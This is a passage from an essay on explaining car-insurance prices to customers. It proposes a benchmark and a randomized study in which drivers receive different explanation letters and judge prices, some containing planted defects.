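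A suitable benchmark would not be hard to build. Each competing method would choose a comparison group for every driver and report the group's claim rate with a range. The organisers would check these against policies they had held back. The score would have to reward both accurate ranges and rates that separate high-risk drivers from low-risk ones, which could be measured with Poisson deviance, the error measure for claim counts. If it rewarded only accurate ranges, a method could score well by comparing every driver with the whole portfolio, which would tell drivers nothing about their own risk.

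Recent investment has gone elsewhere. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Much of the attribution research from those years concerns language models. This work may help developers find faults in powerful AI systems, which is a good reason to fund it, but it is unlikely to produce a claim rate for a 22-year-old driver. Nobody seems to have published how much money goes to explaining prices to customers.

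### Does this need research or only disclosure?

One could argue that little research is left to do. According to *Bridging transparency in insurance claims prediction*, GLMs and similar readable models remain dominant in non-life insurance. The invented insurer wrote its letter using a GLM, some counting and textbook formulas for the ranges. If most real insurers could do the same, drivers could get such letters without new research, once a law required them or a company chose to send them.

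This argument is mostly right about producing the figures, even for insurers that use neural networks. It is less convincing for long tariffs, and disclosing more would not settle which comparison group to use.

The objection fails because the figures might not help. In the bar exam experiment, people who saw true statistics and real past cases were more likely to go along with a discriminatory model. Claim counts could have a similar effect if drivers took any precise number as proof that the price was right. A legislator could reasonably require insurers to give the counts to anyone who asks, since that does little harm. But it would be sensible to find out whether people can use the counts before requiring them in every letter.

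### A study that would test the goal

Researchers could do this without an insurer's permission. They would fit a GLM to part of the French records and take all the claim counts for the letters from the rest, so that the data used to check the model were not also used to fit it. They would then recruit French drivers and calculate a price for each from their real age, region and car, because people are more likely to notice a mistake about themselves than about a fictional driver.

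Each driver would receive one of three kinds of letter at random. All three would list the main factors and how much each added to the price. The first would add nothing else of substance, the second would add changes that would lower the price, and the third would add the claims record of similar drivers, the rate for everyone else and the range. The second and third should be about the same length, because otherwise the experiment might only measure how much people are willing to read.

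Every driver would judge six prices, three of them sound and three with a defect that the researchers had planted.

| Planted defect | Factors only | Factors and possible changes | Factors and claims record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact about the driver | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| A surcharge estimated from only 40 policy-years | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| A factor the researchers had raised by half | Hidden | Hidden | Visible, if the group is large enough |

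In the second row, the letter might report 5 claims in 40 policy-years. That is a rate of 0.125, but the 95% range runs from about 0.04 to 0.29, which includes the French average of about 0.07. A driver who understood the range would see that the surcharge might have no basis. The wrong fact is a control, since readers can spot it in all three letters. If fewer people caught it in the third letter, that would mean the extra figures had distracted them.

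Drivers would accept or contest each price, and would earn a small bonus for contesting defective prices and accepting sound ones. The main result would be the difference between the share of defective prices they contested and the share of sound ones. If the claims record made drivers contest an extra 20% of both, it would only have made them more suspicious. The researchers should also test understanding directly, for example by asking how many of 100 similar drivers would make a claim. Wu's questionnaire is a useful model because it measured what people noticed separately from what they understood. Fairness ratings would be a useful secondary measure.

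If half the drivers contested a given defect after receiving one letter and 60% did after receiving another, the study would need about 390 people per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Three letters would require nearly 1,200 people, far more than the average of 34.5 in the healthcare studies but fewer than some online surveys recruit.

A cooperating insurer could then send the same letters to random groups of customers at renewal, with no planted mistakes, and count how many real errors each group found. If the claims record did not help people in either setting, there would be little reason to print it in every letter. Regulators and consumer organisations might still want the figures, since they have the time and training to check them for drivers.
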